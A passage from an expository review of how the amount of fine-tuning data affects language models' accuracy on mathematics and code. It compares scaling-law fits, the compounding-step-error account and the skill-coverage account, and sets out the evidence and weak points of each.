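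While D<sup>β</sup> is much smaller than D<sub>l</sub>, new examples hardly change the denominator and the loss falls slowly. With the made-up values β = 0.5 and D<sub>l</sub> = 100, going from 100 to 200 examples removes under 4% of the reducible loss, L − E, but going from one million to two million removes 27%. Lin and colleagues call the slow stage the pre-power phase and the later stage the power phase, and *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases.

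Lin and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models on 200 to about 1.6 million examples of translation, summarisation and mixed instructions. Their formula had an average fitting error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for an older power law that also had four adjustable constants. The slow start therefore seems to be a real feature of those loss curves, though none of the three data sets was specifically about mathematics or code.

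Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, write this formula for accuracy by using the error rate in place of the loss:

$$P(D) = (1 - E) - \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}}$$

The formula's curve can rise slowly at first and then speed up, as the MATH scores did. But the early MATH scores are not enough to fix its constants. If the ceiling, 1 − E, is set at 100% and the curve passes through the scores at 940 and 7,500 examples, the accuracy with no fine-tuning data still has to be chosen. If that is 0%, the formula predicts 28% at 480,000 examples, and if it is 2.5%, the formula predicts 50%. Both versions come within 0.3 points of the two scores in between. The measured 40.6% lies between the two predictions, so the formula can fit the result, but a researcher with only the first four scores could not have predicted it.

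### Adding model size

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, looked for a joint law in fine-tuning data and model size. They used models of 1 to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}D^{\beta}} + E$$

with N for the number of parameters and new values for the other constants. In English–German translation, α was 0.52 and β was 0.15 when they updated all of a model's parameters. Doubling the model's size therefore removed about 30% of the reducible loss, while doubling the data removed about 10%. In summarisation the figures were about 15% and 6%.

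Zhang and colleagues compared their formula, which multiplies the terms for model size and data, with one that adds them, A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup> + E. If the terms multiply, a larger model gains less from the same extra data, whereas if they add, the gain is the same at every model size. The two formulas had similar prediction errors. In English–German translation, the error was 0.0048 for the multiplied form and 0.0079 for the added form, and in summarisation the errors were 0.014 and 0.013. Zhang and colleagues chose the multiplied form because it did slightly better on average, and they acknowledge that it lacks a theoretical basis.

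*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes another formula, which combines the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data, and says that other formulas might predict its measurements better.

### Whether there is one law

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that training after pretraining has "no single such law" of the kind known for pretraining, because several quantities vary at once: the size of the base model, the amount of data, the number of parameters the developer trains, and whether data is counted in examples or tokens. Their four data sets came from business tasks such as leasing and customer support, and differed by a factor of about 20 in response tokens per example.

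O'Neill and colleagues found that loss fell as a power law in model size, down to a floor, on all four data sets. They also trained models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples from two of the sets. Tripling the data lowered the loss by about 20% on one set and about 8% on the other, with little difference between model sizes, so the benefit of extra data depended mostly on the data set. They do not call this relationship between data and loss a scaling law, because they tested only three amounts of data and the number of examples and the number of tokens grew together.

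Training settings can change a fitted curve too. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, fine-tuned small models of different sizes on nine language tasks and found clean power laws on only some of them. On one reading test, choosing the settings separately for each model size changed the fitted exponent from −0.30 to −0.22.

A law for loss would not reliably predict how well models do their tasks either. When O'Neill and colleagues kept the model, data set and training method fixed, models with lower loss usually scored better when another model judged their work. This did not hold across model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but worse judged scores. When models were trained repeatedly on the same 5,000 examples, loss on unseen examples was lowest after about two epochs and then rose,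 while judged scores held steady or improved through eight.

### Why a good fit does not identify a cause

In both Li and colleagues' and Dong and colleagues' experiments, the number of updates increased with the number of examples. If the batch size was constant, replacing D with the number of updates in any of the accuracy formulas would change the constants but not how well the formula fits. The curve therefore cannot separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more updates.

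The constants are also hard to interpret. D<sub>l</sub> in the rectified law is naturally read as knowledge from pretraining, but Lin and colleagues estimated it from the bend in the curve and did not measure that knowledge separately. Poorly trained models at small data sizes could produce a similar bend. Lin and colleagues reduced this risk by searching for good settings for each model, which many studies of mathematics and code did not do.

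Different mechanisms can also produce the same formula. Hernandez and colleagues note that power laws arise from many sources, and Guo and colleagues derive one by assuming that some skills appear only rarely in the training data. Conversely, one mechanism can be compatible with several formulas. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning, derives both a log-linear curve and an S-shaped one as approximations to a single mathematical model.

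Even accurate prediction would not settle the matter. Krajewski and colleagues compared their formula with a more flexible one by using both to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, and the average errors were 2.0 and 2.5 percentage points.

Experiments that hold one candidate cause fixed are more informative. O'Neill and colleagues compared repeated training on 5,000 examples with training on 10,000 different ones, keeping the total number of examples processed the same. The fresh examples gave a lower loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Longer training cannot explain that difference. However, the experiment measured loss on business tasks, so it does not show how much of the improvement in mathematics and coding has the same cause.

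## The view that more data makes existing ability reliable

On this view, pretraining has already taught a model how to solve most of the test problems, but the model still often makes mistakes, and fine-tuning on more solutions makes them less frequent. The best-known evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who investigated why their scores improved.

### Many attempts against one

"Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities" reports results for LLaMA-2 7B fine-tuned on 7,500 examples for each benchmark, with 256 answers sampled for every test problem. At least one of the 256 was right for 97.7% of the GSM8K problems and for 72.0% of a 500-problem sample from MATH. With a single answer per problem, the model scored 49.5% on GSM8K and 7.9% on MATH.

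In one of their examples of this failure, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The model correctly found that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, but then added the three numbers and got 605 instead of 595. Another answer sampled from the same model gave the correct total, as did the model trained on 960,000 examples.

As the training set grew, pass@256 changed only slightly, while the share of correct answers among the 256 rose steeply. Li and colleagues concluded that the gains come mainly from stability, not from a stronger ability to solve problems. LLaMA-2 7B's scores are consistent with this. Even with the largest training sets, its single-answer scores of 82.6% and 40.6% were lower than the shares of problems it could solve within 256 attempts after training on 7,500 examples.

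The GSM8K result is limited evidence because pass@256 started so close to 100% that it had little room to rise, whatever the model learned. MATH is the better test, and the model found no right answer in 256 attempts for 28% of the sampled problems. Even a 1% chance per attempt usually produces a right answer within 256 attempts, so most of these problems were nearly out of the model's reach. Some of the right answers may also have been lucky, an issue that later studies of pass@k examined.

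Li and colleagues also measured the "existing" ability after fine-tuning rather than before. They justified this by citing earlier findings that fine-tuning does not add capabilities, which is close to what they set out to show. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason for caution. Sampling N answers tends to succeed when the model's probability of giving good responses is at least about 1/N of their probability in the training distribution. They prove that next-token training can achieve this with fewer examples than it needs for a low loss, and with fewer still when N is large. A model that is learning something new by imitation might therefore have a high pass@256 and a poor pass@1 early in training.

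### How small errors compound

A worked solution has several steps, and one wrong step usually spoils the answer. Li and colleagues modelled this as

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{final}} = (\text{Acc}_{\text{step}})^{s}$$

where s is the number of steps in the benchmark's own solution. They grouped the GSM8K test problems by s, measured the average accuracy of each group, and found the step accuracy that best fitted all the groups. The estimates were 78.9%, 89.7% and 94.2% for models trained on 7,500, 120,000 and 960,000 examples. The table below puts these into the formula. GSM8K has no 20-step problems, so the last column is an extrapolation.

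| Training examples | Step accuracy | 2 steps | 5 steps | 8 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 78.9 | 62 | 31 | 15 | 1 |
| 120,000 | 89.7 | 80 | 58 | 42 | 11 |
| 960,000 | 94.2 | 89 | 74 | 62 | 30 |

Step accuracy rises by 2.7 points per doubling of the data between the first two rows, but by only 1.5 points between the last two. The gain on two-step problems also shrinks, from 4.6 points per doubling to 2.8. On eight-step problems the gain stays at 6.7 points, and on 20-step problems it grows from 2.6 to 6.3. Accuracy on long problems can therefore rise faster even as gains in step accuracy shrink. This could help explain why LLaMA-2 7B's MATH scores rose slowly at first and faster later, although Li and colleagues estimated step accuracy only on GSM8K.

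*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task a model completes with probability q has about ln q / ln p steps. For q = 50%, the three estimates of p above give 2.9, 6.4 and 11.6 steps. On a benchmark of short problems, the improvement from 6.4 to 11.6 steps would appear as a modest gain.

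Li and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes on GSM8K into calculation errors and reasoning errors, such as overlooking a condition or confusing two concepts. As the training set grew, calculation errors fell faster than reasoning errors and made up a smaller share of the mistakes. This fits the idea that a model knows the method but makes mistakes in carrying it out. However, they counted misjudging how quantities relate as a calculation error, and many people would call that a reasoning error.

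### Testing the step model

The step accuracies in the table are calculated from the final accuracies they are supposed to explain, so the two must rise together, and the rise alone is no evidence for the model. A better test is the formula's prediction of how fast accuracy should fall as problems get longer, and the fit was imperfect. When Li and colleagues fitted the curve to the four groups of problems with the fewest steps, accuracy on the three groups with the most steps was well below it.

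Differences in difficulty between problems would have raised accuracy in the long groups above what a uniform step accuracy predicts. Suppose that, at every length, the model gets every step right on half the problems and 80% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy on eight-step problems is then 58%, compared with 43% if it got 90% of steps right on every problem. The shortfall in the long groups therefore suggests that the steps in long problems are harder for the model, or that its accuracy declines as a solution goes on.

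Li and colleagues suspected that complex problems were too rare in their training data. They resampled the 960,000 examples to include a larger proportion of long solutions, and accuracy rose significantly on the more complex problems while hardly changing on simple ones. Overall accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.8%. (The model scored 82.6% after training on the full set, so both runs probably used smaller samples of it.) The model seems to have learned something particular to long problems, perhaps kinds of step that seldom occur in short ones. If more data only made the model more careful at every step, the mix of lengths should have mattered little.

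Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo find the first wrong step in the models' answers. On average, it came 67.1% of the way through with 7,500 training examples, 83.9% with 120,000 and 90.9% with 960,000. Whether this supports the step model depends on how they counted answers with no errors, which they do not report. If they left those answers out, the shift is too large for the step model. With five equally reliable steps, the model predicts that the first error in a wrong answer would come on average 51% of the way through at the lowest step accuracy and 58% at the highest. If they counted an answer with no errors as 100%, the model predicts 66%, 81% and 89%, which is close to what they found, but the measure then mostly repeats the final accuracy.

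#### Whether steps are equally reliable

The usual objection to the formula, that errors are not independent, matters less than it seems. If one wrong step ruins an answer, later steps don't affect the score, so the formula holds as long as each step has the same chance of being right when all earlier steps were right.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's chance of making a mistake stays constant from step to step. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived one per turn, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced each model's earlier answers with correct ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the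 start, though only slightly for the largest models. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy fell further, except in Qwen3 models that reason before each answer, which were not affected.

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, compared models' written steps with exact solutions to puzzles of 5 to 50 steps. They used a formula that assumes each model has a fixed chance of getting each step right and must get every step right to solve the puzzle. On two of the three kinds of puzzle, this explained over 90% of the variation in final accuracy. It worked badly on the third, which involves tracking alliances and rivalries among ten agents. The formula predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on that puzzle, would solve 48% of the five-step problems and 23% of the ten-step ones, but it solved 35% and 5%. Across all the puzzles, 14.5% of correct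 answers came after a wrong step, which the formula does not allow for.

A model may also solve each step separately but fail when the steps are combined. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) joined pairs of GSM8K questions so that the answer to one became a number in the other. If success on the two questions were independent, a model's accuracy on the pair would be the product of its accuracies on each. Cheaper models that did about as well as others on ordinary GSM8K did much worse on the joined questions. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a "composition gap", in which a model solves the parts of a problem but not the whole, in 33–48% of problem families, depending on the model. Removing cases caused by grading errors lowered this to 24–37%.

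Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that correctness depends on a few decisive tokens rather than equally on all parts of an answer, so accuracy need not fall steadily with length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That description seems fair here too. The formula shows how a small gain per step can become a large gain per problem, but the estimated step accuracies are averages over steps that differ considerably.

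### What theory says about imitating long solutions

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions is a form of behavior cloning, in which a program learns to copy an expert using only recordings of what the expert did. Researchers have long worried that errors compound in this kind of imitation learning, because one mistake can take the program into a situation the expert never demonstrated, where it is likely to make more mistakes. For a task of H steps with a single score at the end, the standard analysis guarantees only that the program's score falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to H/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

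Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a better guarantee for the kind of loss used in fine-tuning. If the score runs from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{expert's score} - \text{student's score} \le \frac{8\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of different behaviors the student could learn. H does not appear in it. The main idea of the proof is to look at whole solutions instead of single steps. Until their first disagreement, student and expert follow the same path, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whether one follows the student's path or the expert's. Training on the expert's solutions therefore controls the errors the student will make on its own.

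This result is compatible with errors compounding across steps. If the chance of going wrong somewhere in a solution stays the same as solutions get longer, the error per step must shrink. It can shrink because a longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from. The guarantee requires that |Π| not grow with H, which is plausible when the student uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does.

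Its other conditions fit Li and colleagues' experiment poorly. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation, but GPT-4 Turbo chose its tokens partly at random. For such an expert, Foster and colleagues' guarantee improves in general only with the square root of n. The student must also be able to represent the expert's behavior exactly, which is unlikely when a 7-billion-parameter model imitates a much stronger one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied students that cannot do this, such as a weak model trained on a powerful teacher. They found that next-token training can then magnify the unavoidable mismatch by a factor that grows at least in proportion to H, and that more demonstrations do not remove this part of the error.

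Foster and colleagues' own experiments gave mixed results. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the student's shortfall did not grow as they lengthened the task from 50 to 500 steps. It did grow with length when they trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to close sequences of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer sequences requiring more complex behavior.

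#### Accumulated and amplified errors

In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) built a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Its task is linear regression, which means finding the D hidden weights that relate inputs to outputs. The teacher's chain of thought is a series of K improving estimates of these weights, produced by gradient descent, a standard method of reducing error step by step. The model uses a simplified form of attention, the central component of a transformer, and learns to produce each estimate from the one before. At test time, it repeats this step more times than in training.

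When the layer has not learned the rule fully, errors can grow in two ways. Let z be the error in one direction after t steps and c a fixed error that each step adds:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + c \qquad\text{or}\qquad z_{t+1} = r z_t + c,\quad |r|>1$$

In the left-hand case, each step adds an error and leaves earlier errors unchanged, so the total error grows in proportion to t and the squared error grows as t². In the right-hand case, each step also magnifies the earlier errors, so the total grows exponentially. With c = 1 and r = 1.1, the total error after 50 steps is 50 in the left-hand case and about 1,164 in the right-hand case. After 10 steps the totals are 10 and about 16, so a test on short problems could easily miss the difference.

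The number of solved examples in each prompt and the total amount of reasoning in the training data determine which case occurs. Takanami and Pehlevan measure the amount of reasoning as M(K − 1)/D, where M is the number of training tasks. When a prompt contains fewer examples than there are weights, increasing this amount takes the layer through four stages: errors accumulate, then amplify, then stay bounded, and finally the layer reproduces gradient descent exactly and can continue it beyond the length of the training solutions. More reasoning data can therefore make long reasoning worse before making it better, because in the second stage the layer has begun to use its own previous estimate but has not yet learned to correct it.

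The same rise and fall in error appeared when they trained full attention layers, including the softmax kind that language models use. In those layers, though, accumulation and amplification were less clearly separated. They suggest that this pattern may explain why some models get worse and then recover during fine-tuning on long chains of thought. This is still a conjecture, because regression with a fixed update rule is far simpler than mathematics in words.

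### Why reliability should need a million examples

It is not obvious why a model that can already do the mathematics should need hundreds of thousands more solutions to do it consistently. After fine-tuning on 7,500 examples, LLaMA-2 7B could already add 175, 140 and 280 on some attempts. The projects LIMO and s1 later got models to reason well with about a thousand examples or fewer.

Reliability improved slowly in Li and colleagues' estimates. The error rate per step fell from 21.1% to 10.3% and then 5.8%, or by about 16–17% with each doubling of the data. If that rate continued, reaching 99% accuracy per step would take about nine more doublings, to roughly half a billion examples. The estimates don't explain why so much data is needed.

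Neither theory describes a pretrained model that already has an ability but uses it unreliably. Foster and colleagues' students started from random parameters, and the layer in Takanami and Pehlevan's model is learning its update rule for the first time. Takanami and Pehlevan's model does give a reason for needing a lot of data, since the training solutions must be varied enough to determine the whole rule. Foster and colleagues' guarantees set an upper limit on the student's shortfall. With each doubling of the data, that limit halves for a predictable teacher and falls by 29% for a random one. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2 7B's shortfall against GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 94.8%, fell by about 17% per doubling. This slower fall is consistent with the guarantees, because |Π| is so large for a model with billions of parameters that the limits barely constrain the shortfall for training sets of this size.

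Li and colleagues' experiment cannot separate reliability from other causes either. Its larger runs also covered more questions and involved more updates. Cobbe and colleagues raised single-guess accuracy by repeating the same data, so some reliability may come from longer training alone.

A step accuracy of 78.9% could describe a model that gets every kind of step right 78.9% of the time, or one that always gets some kinds right and always gets the rest wrong. The high pass@256 on GSM8K rules out the second possibility, because a model that could never do a fifth of the steps would fail many problems on all 256 attempts. But a model might still be reliable on common steps and rarely succeed on unusual ones. In that case, a larger training set would help mainly by including more examples of the unusual steps, as the gains from resampling long solutions suggest.

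## The view that more data covers more skills

Another explanation is that ability is a collection of separate skills, many of them rare. A small training set has no examples of most of the rare skills, so a larger one helps by covering more of those skills. That would explain why accuracy keeps rising long after a model has learned the common methods.

### Common and rare skills

The idea comes from research on pretraining. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a language model's knowledge consists of indivisible units called quanta. A unit might be a fact, a small algorithm or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. They conjectured that a model either has or has not learned a given unit, that it learns the most useful units first, and that how often each unit is needed to predict text follows a power law.

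Suppose the k-th most common unit matters in a share p<sub>k</sub> of all samples, proportional to k<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. A model that has learned the first n units then has a reducible loss proportional to n<sup>−α</sup>. If a model needs τ examples of a unit to learn it, a training set of D samples teaches every unit with at least τ examples, and the rarest of these satisfies Dp<sub>n</sub> = τ. It follows that

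$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L(D) - L_\infty \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

With α = 0.4, each doubling of the data removes about 18% of the reducible loss. The overall loss curve is smooth even though the model learns each unit abruptly.

Using a task with 500 parts, Michaud and colleagues confirmed that this can happen. In each part, a small network had to predict whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. Each part used a different set of three bits, and the frequencies of the parts followed a power law. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 5 million samples, the network went abruptly from failing a part to solving it, roughly in order from the most frequent part to the least. The average loss fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law.

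A smaller example shows where log-linear growth could come from. Suppose three skills appear in each training sample with probabilities 1/2, 1/20 and 1/200, and one appearance is enough to learn a skill. The table gives the chance, in percent, that each skill has appeared at least once.

| Training samples | Skill in 1 of 2 samples | Skill in 1 of 20 | Skill in 1 of 200 | Expected share of skills covered |
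|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 19 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 40 | 5 | 48 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 39 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The first two tenfold increases in data add 30 and 31 points, so the curve is almost log-linear at first. The third adds only 20 because the model is running out of skills to learn. A fourth skill, found in one of every 2,000 samples, would extend the straight part of the curve.

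### From missed skills to a formula

Guo and colleagues applied this idea to fine-tuning. They kept the questions and the teacher the same and varied r, the number of correct solutions per question. They call this fixed-source synthesis, and adding new questions or teachers source expansion.

Let q be the chance that a given skill appears when the teacher writes one solution to every question. After r rounds of this, the chance that the skill has still not appeared is (1 − q)<sup>r</sup>. If one appearance is enough, and the test score is a weighted sum of the skills covered, then

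$$P(r) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^r\right]$$

where the average runs over all skills, weighted by how much each contributes to the score, and a model with every skill scores 1. Skills with q = 0 never appear, however many solutions the teacher writes. They limit accuracy to a ceiling P<sub>∞</sub>, which is 1 minus their total weight. The rest of the shortfall comes from skills that could appear but have not yet done so:

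$$P_\infty - P(r) = \int_0^1 (1-q)^r\, g(q)\,dq$$

Here g(q) is the weight of skills with frequency q. When r is large, the common skills have almost certainly appeared, so only small values of q matter, and for these (1 − q)<sup>r</sup> is close to e<sup>−rq</sup>. Guo and colleagues assume that g(q) is close to cq<sup>α−1</sup> for small q, which makes rare skills plentiful. (This α is not the same as the one in Michaud and colleagues' formula.) Replacing rq with u moves r outside the integral:

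$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rq}\,c\,q^{\alpha-1}\,dq = c\,r^{-\alpha}\int_0^\infty e^{-u}u^{\alpha-1}\,du = A\,r^{-\alpha}$$

This gives

$$P(r) \approx P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}$$

which is the rectified scaling law without its term for pre-learned data. Each doubling of r closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, about 29% if α is 0.5. If α is close to zero, the curve is nearly log-linear over a wide range.

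The derivation assumes that a model learns a skill from one appearance, that skills contribute additively to the score, that each round of solutions is independent of the others, and that the frequencies of rare skills follow a power law. Without the power law, each added solution still raises accuracy by less than the one before, but the gap may close exponentially instead. This happens in the example with three skills, where the gap is a sum of three exponentials.

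The assumption that skills add up is the hardest to reconcile with mathematics, where one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. Suppose a problem needs both of the rarer skills in the example above. If skills add up, each is worth half the credit, and a model's expected score after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 samples is 3%, 23%, 69% and 100%. If there is no credit without both skills, and the skills appear independently, the expected scores are about 0%, 2%, 39% and 99%. The slow start in the second set of scores looks more like LLaMA-2 7B's early scores on MATH, and the formula for P(r) cannot reproduce it.

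The gap between pass@1 and pass@256 in Li and colleagues' GSM8K results suggests that their model had only partly learned many skills, which also fits poorly with the assumption that one appearance is enough to learn a skill. Michaud and colleagues' threshold τ allows for skills that take more than one example to learn, but in their model, too, a skill is either learned or not.

### More solutions to the same questions

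Guo and colleagues tested the formula in over 500 fine-tuning runs. Most runs used 1,833 mathematics and 2,010 physics questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. DeepSeek-V3.1 or the weaker Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote up to 32 correct solutions per question, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these solutions. Scores are pass@1, averaged over eight attempts.

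Scores generally rose with the number of solutions per question. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as teacher, Llama's mathematics score rose from 29.3% with one solution to 31.8% with two, 32.4% with four, 34.7% with eight, 36.7% with 16 and 38.6% with 32. Guo and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, and the gain per added solution did shrink. But the last doubling added 1.9 points, about the average for a doubling, so there is little sign that scores were approaching a ceiling.

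For a stricter test, they fitted the formula to the runs with up to 16 solutions per question and predicted the scores at 32. Across eight combinations of teacher, student and subject, the average error was 0.45 points. A log-linear curve fitted to the same runs had an average error of 0.54 points, and using the score at 16 solutions as the prediction gave 0.85. The formula's advantage over the log-linear curve is smaller than the variation between repeated training runs, which was typically about half a point. The forecasts are therefore better evidence that scores rise smoothly and predictably than that rare skills cause the rise.

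The stronger teacher gave better results for both students.

| Student and subject | Qwen2.5-72B teacher, 16 solutions | Qwen2.5-72B teacher, 32 | DeepSeek-V3.1 teacher, 16 | DeepSeek-V3.1 teacher, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, mathematics | 32.9 | 33.8 | 39.8 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 34.1 | 34.0 | 36.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, physics | 25.6 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, physics | 26.9 | 26.7 | 31.1 | 32.7 |

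Guo and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher raises the ceiling on student performance, because its solutions contain skills that never appear in the weaker teacher's. Llama did stop improving by 32 solutions with the weaker teacher, but every student still gained between 1.6 and 2.6 points from the last doubling with the stronger one, so the higher ceiling is an extrapolation. They also dropped questions for which a teacher gave too few correct solutions, so DeepSeek-V3.1's training sets may have contained more of the hard questions.

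Another weakness of these runs as evidence about skills is that every student trained for eight epochs, so 32 times as many solutions also meant roughly 32 times as many updates.

### New questions against more solutions

Guo and colleagues' second set of experiments largely avoids that problem. They compared training sets of equal size, made from a quarter, half or all of the questions. For example, the set with a quarter of the questions had four solutions per question when the set with all of them had one. They also trained for the same number of epochs, so the runs had a similar number of updates.

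In physics, the full pool did best at every training-set size. In mathematics, the quarter-size pool did equally well when the training sets were small but fell behind as they grew. A larger test used a mix of science and mathematics questions, with Qwen3-4B as the student. Adding more solutions for the same 80,000 or 160,000 questions raised the score only slightly, while adding new questions with one solution each raised it steeply. The gap widened up to the largest training set, which had 320,000 examples. This is the best evidence here for the coverage view, because longer training cannot easily explain it.

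New questions written by a model did not have the same effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about four new questions for each original one. Adding these questions and their solutions improved results over a smaller set with only the original questions and the same number of solutions per question. When the two sets were the same size, student models did better with more solutions to the original questions. Guo and colleagues infer that the synthetic questions added few new skills. They tested only one way of writing them, and the teacher model also supplied the reference answers, so errors in those answers may have made the questions less useful.

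They also tried eight other ways of producing the mathematics solutions, such as sampling with less randomness, choosing solutions that differed from one another, asking the teacher to answer as various characters, and rewriting wrong solutions. Averaged over all training-set sizes, the effects ranged from a loss of 0.99 points to a gain of 0.35. In physics, using characters made the wording of the solutions more varied, but the student's best score fell by 0.84 points.

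Solutions that are worded differently may still use the same reasoning, though. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training solutions, using twelve teacher models gave better results than using one. Choosing solutions that used different approaches helped even with a single teacher. These gains appeared after a later stage of reinforcement learning, so the two results are not directly comparable.

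In physics, Guo and colleagues also trained without filtering out wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions rose from 3.3% to 43.2%, but the best score still rose by 0.31 points. The unfiltered set also kept questions that the teacher had trouble answering. When they used only the questions that had passed the filter, leaving in wrong solutions lowered the score by 0.51 ± 0.45 points. The extra questions may have made up for the errors, although both effects are small.

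#### Evidence from larger sets

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied much larger sets with long chains of thought. They collected mathematics and code questions, had DeepSeek-R1 answer them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven sets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. The first four sets had one solution per question, so they grew only by adding questions. The last three also had more solutions per question, and the final set covered about 383,000 questions with an average of nearly six solutions each.

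Both kinds of growth improved accuracy. Adding 16,000 mathematics examples between the third and fourth sets raised accuracy by 4 points on AIME 2024 and 2 points on AIME 2025. Between the sixth and seventh sets, the number of solutions nearly doubled while the questions stayed much the same, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3% to 49.3%. Liu and colleagues trained on each set until accuracy stopped rising, so the smaller sets' lower scores were not due to too few epochs.

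To compare the two kinds of growth, they fitted

$$z = a\log_2 x + b\log_2 y + c$$

where z is the average score on four mathematics and coding tests, x is the number of questions and y is the number of solutions per question. They found a = 4.83 and b = 2.64, and concluded that adding questions may have the greater effect.

Liu and colleagues standardised both logarithms before fitting, so the coefficient of 4.83 is the gain from increasing log<sub>2</sub>x by one standard deviation across the seven sets, not the gain from doubling x. Dividing each coefficient by the standard deviation of its logarithm gives the points gained per doubling. The number of questions grew more than tenfold and the number of solutions per question nearly sixfold, so the standard deviations probably differ. If the standard deviation for questions were 1.8 times the one for solutions per question, doubling either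 number would add the same number of points.

The fit explains 98.9% of the variation in scores, but it has three adjustable constants and only seven data points. Questions and solutions also increased together for part of the series, and all the information about extra solutions comes from the last three sets. The regression is therefore weak evidence about which kind of growth matters more, and Guo and colleagues' comparisons at equal size are more informative.

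*Klear-AgentForge* (2025) compared software agents trained on one working session per task with agents trained on sessions drawn at random from a set that had several for some tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were about the same at every training set size tested. However, the two kinds of training set may have been quite similar. The full set had about 66,000 sessions, and the source had 12,000 tasks. If every task had the same number of sessions, a random draw of 6,000 sessions would still cover about 4,900 tasks, compared with 6,000 at one session per task, so the comparison could not have shown much benefit from covering more tasks.

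A very small experiment in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) compared sets that differed more. Ten problems with five solutions each were about as useful as 50 problems with one each. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' mathematics results, where the number of questions mattered only in larger sets. With so few examples, a model may mainly learn to write long solutions, which it can learn from almost any problem.

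### The search for the skills themselves

The coverage view would be much stronger if researchers could list the skills in a training set and observe a model learning them one by one. No one has done this for supervised fine-tuning, though several studies have nearly done so in other settings.

Michaud and colleagues looked for units inside the smallest Pythia language model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting those that encode words. They grouped 10,000 correctly predicted tokens by how each would change the model's parameters in training, assuming that similar changes indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank, following a power law with an exponent of −1.24. The loss curve predicted −1.08, but the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2.

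Michaud and colleagues also found that most tokens became easier to predict at several model sizes instead of all at once. The theory can explain this only if each of these predictions depends on many units. They call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest", and suggest that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 pretraining runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short period and then levelled off. The times of these drops roughly followed a power law, and adding the drops together reproduced the overall loss curve. When they gave more weight to text whose tokens the model was about to learn, the loss fell 11% faster.

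*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) also reports groups of related examples that a model learned together while its overall loss fell smoothly. The experiments used synthetic arithmetic and English text. Both studies make stepwise learning more plausible, but a token or a group of examples is not necessarily a skill, and fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a lot.

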